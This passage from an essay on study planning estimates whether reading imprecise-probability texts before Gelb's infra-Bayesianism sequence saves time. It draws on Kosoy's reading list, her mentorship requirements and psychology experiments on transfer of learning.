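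Gelb's first part is about 16,500 characters long, including its comments, and the second is about 31,000. If the other three are about as long as the second, the five parts total 140,500 characters, or 47 pages, slightly more than Miranda's survey. If the proofs take as much time again, the sequence takes as long as reading 94 pages, or 19 to 47 hours. That is enough time to follow the sequence carefully, but not to do research with it.

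### What preparation would have to save

Preparation saves time only if it shortens the later study by more than the preparation takes. The last column of the table shows how much each kind of preparation would have to shorten a 200-hour study of infra-Bayesianism, like Parker and Garrod's.

| Preparation | Estimate | Hours | Saving needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walley's whole book | 9 chapters × 15–30 hours | 135–270 | 68% to 135% |
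| Walley's chapters 2 and 3 | 2 chapters × 15–30 hours | 30–60 | 15% to 30% |
| The whole 2024 summer school | 28 hours + 28 of private study | 56 | 28% |
| Its introduction and decision lectures | 9 hours + 9 of private study | 18 | 9% |
| Miranda's survey | 42 pages at 2–5 an hour | 8–21 | 4% to 11% |
| The theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia | a guess | 2–4 | 1% to 2% |

Reading Walley's book first could hardly save as much time as it takes, because at the slower reading speed the book takes longer than the whole study it is meant to shorten. Miranda's survey might save as much time as it takes, because a learner who misunderstands what a credal set is could easily lose ten hours out of 200.

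But reading Miranda's survey first would take longer overall for somebody who plans to read only Gelb's sequence. The survey's 42 pages are 45 percent of the sequence's 94, so it would have to cut the time for the sequence by nearly half, whatever the reader's speed. It cannot do that, because a reader who already knew credal sets could skip only about a thousand words of the third part and read the rest a little faster. Reading the encyclopedia first might save about as much time as it takes.

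These figures leave out the value of learning imprecise probability for its own sake, which may be considerable for a statistician or philosopher. They also omit the harm from habits a reader later has to unlearn, which a full course is most likely to instill.

### The reading that Kosoy recommends

Kosoy's reading list covers her whole research programme, of which infra-Bayesianism is one part. She warned that many entries might not be the best sources and that she had not read all of them in full. In a later comment, she said she still used the list with the people she mentors through MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and kept it more or less up to date.

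For most of the books, she points to particular chapters or parts.

| Subject | Book | What she singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis | Kreyszig, *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* | chapters 1–4 |
| Probability | Durrett, *Probability: Theory and Examples* | chapters 4–6 |
| Game theory | Karlin and Peres, *Game Theory, Alive* | nothing in particular |
| Markov decision processes | Feinberg and Shwartz, *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* | chapters 1–3 |
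| Learning theory | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms* | part I and chapter 21 |
| Bandits | Lattimore and Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms* | parts II, III, V and VIII |

The list continues with research papers, mostly on regret bounds in reinforcement learning, followed by "Robust/infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning" as one entry under the learning-theoretic agenda. None of the textbooks is about imprecise probability. The closest material is the game theory, which also uses the maximin rule.

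This is only moderate evidence against studying imprecise probability first. Kosoy had read little of it when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism, so she may not know which books on it to recommend, and she invited readers to suggest better sources. But she has watched several groups of researchers learn from the list, and some of them completed projects with it. If they had kept getting stuck on credal sets, she would have had good reason to add something.

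A long course in imprecise probability would also leave less time for the mathematics on the list. The seven chapters on functional analysis and probability alone would take 105 to 210 hours at the same rate, somewhat less than Walley's book. Readers need functional analysis and measure theory for Gelb's proofs whichever route they take, and Demski named both among the requirements in his job advertisement. A newcomer who has a few hundred hours and spends them on Walley will reach the third part of Gelb's sequence knowing a great deal about lower previsions but unable to follow the proofs.

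### What mentors ask for

Kosoy's requirements for researchers support the same conclusion. Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, required applicants to have a strong mathematical background and experience of proving nontrivial original theorems. Academic publications were highly desirable, and familiarity with the fields on her reading list earned "bonus points". She described a typical applicant as a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science but did not insist on credentials. She planned to test applicants on several mathematics problems.

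She cancelled the programme for lack of funding, but set the same requirements when she recruited fellows for summer 2026. Neither call mentions imprecise probability. By these criteria, an applicant with a month to prepare would do better to practise proofs or read a chapter on bandits.

The 2025 programme was to run from 31 May to 31 August, about 13 weeks, or 520 hours at 40 hours a week. Participants were to learn the agenda from the reading list and video lectures, choose a project, and write up an existing idea in more detail or with more rigour. Reading Walley's book would have taken between a quarter and a half of those hours.

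Knowing imprecise probability would help with some projects. When a prospective applicant asked what the projects would be, Kosoy gave nine examples, two of which have credal sets in their titles. One is the learnability of decision rules for credal sets. Somebody who already knew maximality, E-admissibility and Hurwicz's rule would presumably start with several rules to investigate, while somebody who had read only Gelb would know one. The other generalises string diagrams, a graphical notation for combining processes, to credal sets. The remaining seven include agents that reason about their own thinking, and results from algorithmic information theory. A newcomer who has chosen a project can judge much better how much imprecise probability to read, and can still read it then.

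### Experiments on learning one subject before another

Psychologists have tested a simpler version of this question by asking whether learning one subject helps with another that has the same structure. In an experiment published in 1989, Miriam Bassok and Keith Holyoak studied students who had learned either arithmetic progressions in algebra or constant acceleration in physics, which use the same mathematics. A sequence that starts at 5 and rises by 3 each time reaches 32 at its tenth term, just as a car that starts at 5 metres per second and speeds up by 3 metres per second every second reaches 32 metres per second after nine seconds.

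Bassok and Holyoak found that students who had learned the algebra usually recognised that its methods would solve the physics problems, but students who had learned the physics hardly ever applied it to the algebra problems. This is probably because the physics students had learned the equations as facts about moving objects, while the algebra students had met the same pattern in many settings.

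Walley's theory introduces a lower expectation as a price somebody would pay, which may tie the idea to betting just as the physics lessons tied their ideas to motion. If so, a short introduction that defines it as a minimum over a set, and uses bets only as examples, would prepare a reader for infra-Bayesianism better than one built on prices. This extrapolates from school mathematics, but it fits the fact that reading lower expectations as prices causes trouble when a credal set is supposed to be a hypothesis.

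Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler reported in 2008 that abstract examples also helped undergraduates more than concrete ones did. Their students learned a small system of rules that works like addition on a clock with three hours. Some learned it with meaningless symbols, and others with familiar objects such as measuring cups, where two cups, each two-thirds full, make one full cup with a third left over. The students then had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar children's game with the same structure, and those who had learned with symbols did better.

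Other researchers disputed what this showed. Dirk De Bock and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2011 and got the same result, but they also added a test in a concrete setting, where students who had learned from concrete examples were able to apply their knowledge. De Bock's group also questioned whether the students who learned with symbols had understood the general idea or had only learned to follow rules. Their evidence suggests that learners transfer knowledge best to material that resembles what they practised on, which would favour practising on infra-Bayesian problems from the start.

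These results apply only partly to researchers. The participants were students learning short pieces of elementary mathematics, while a doctoral student in mathematics has had years of practice in noticing that two structures are the same. The paired subjects also matched completely, whereas imprecise probability matches infra-Bayesianism only in the crisp case and before any evidence arrives. Bassok and Holyoak studied whether students would notice the connection unprompted, but Gelb tells her readers at the start of the third part that credal sets come from imprecise probability.

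The experiments also measured how well people did on the second subject without counting the time they had spent on the first, but a newcomer choosing a route has to count that time. Even if a week on lower previsions made somebody noticeably better at Appel's exercises, a week on the exercises themselves might have helped more.
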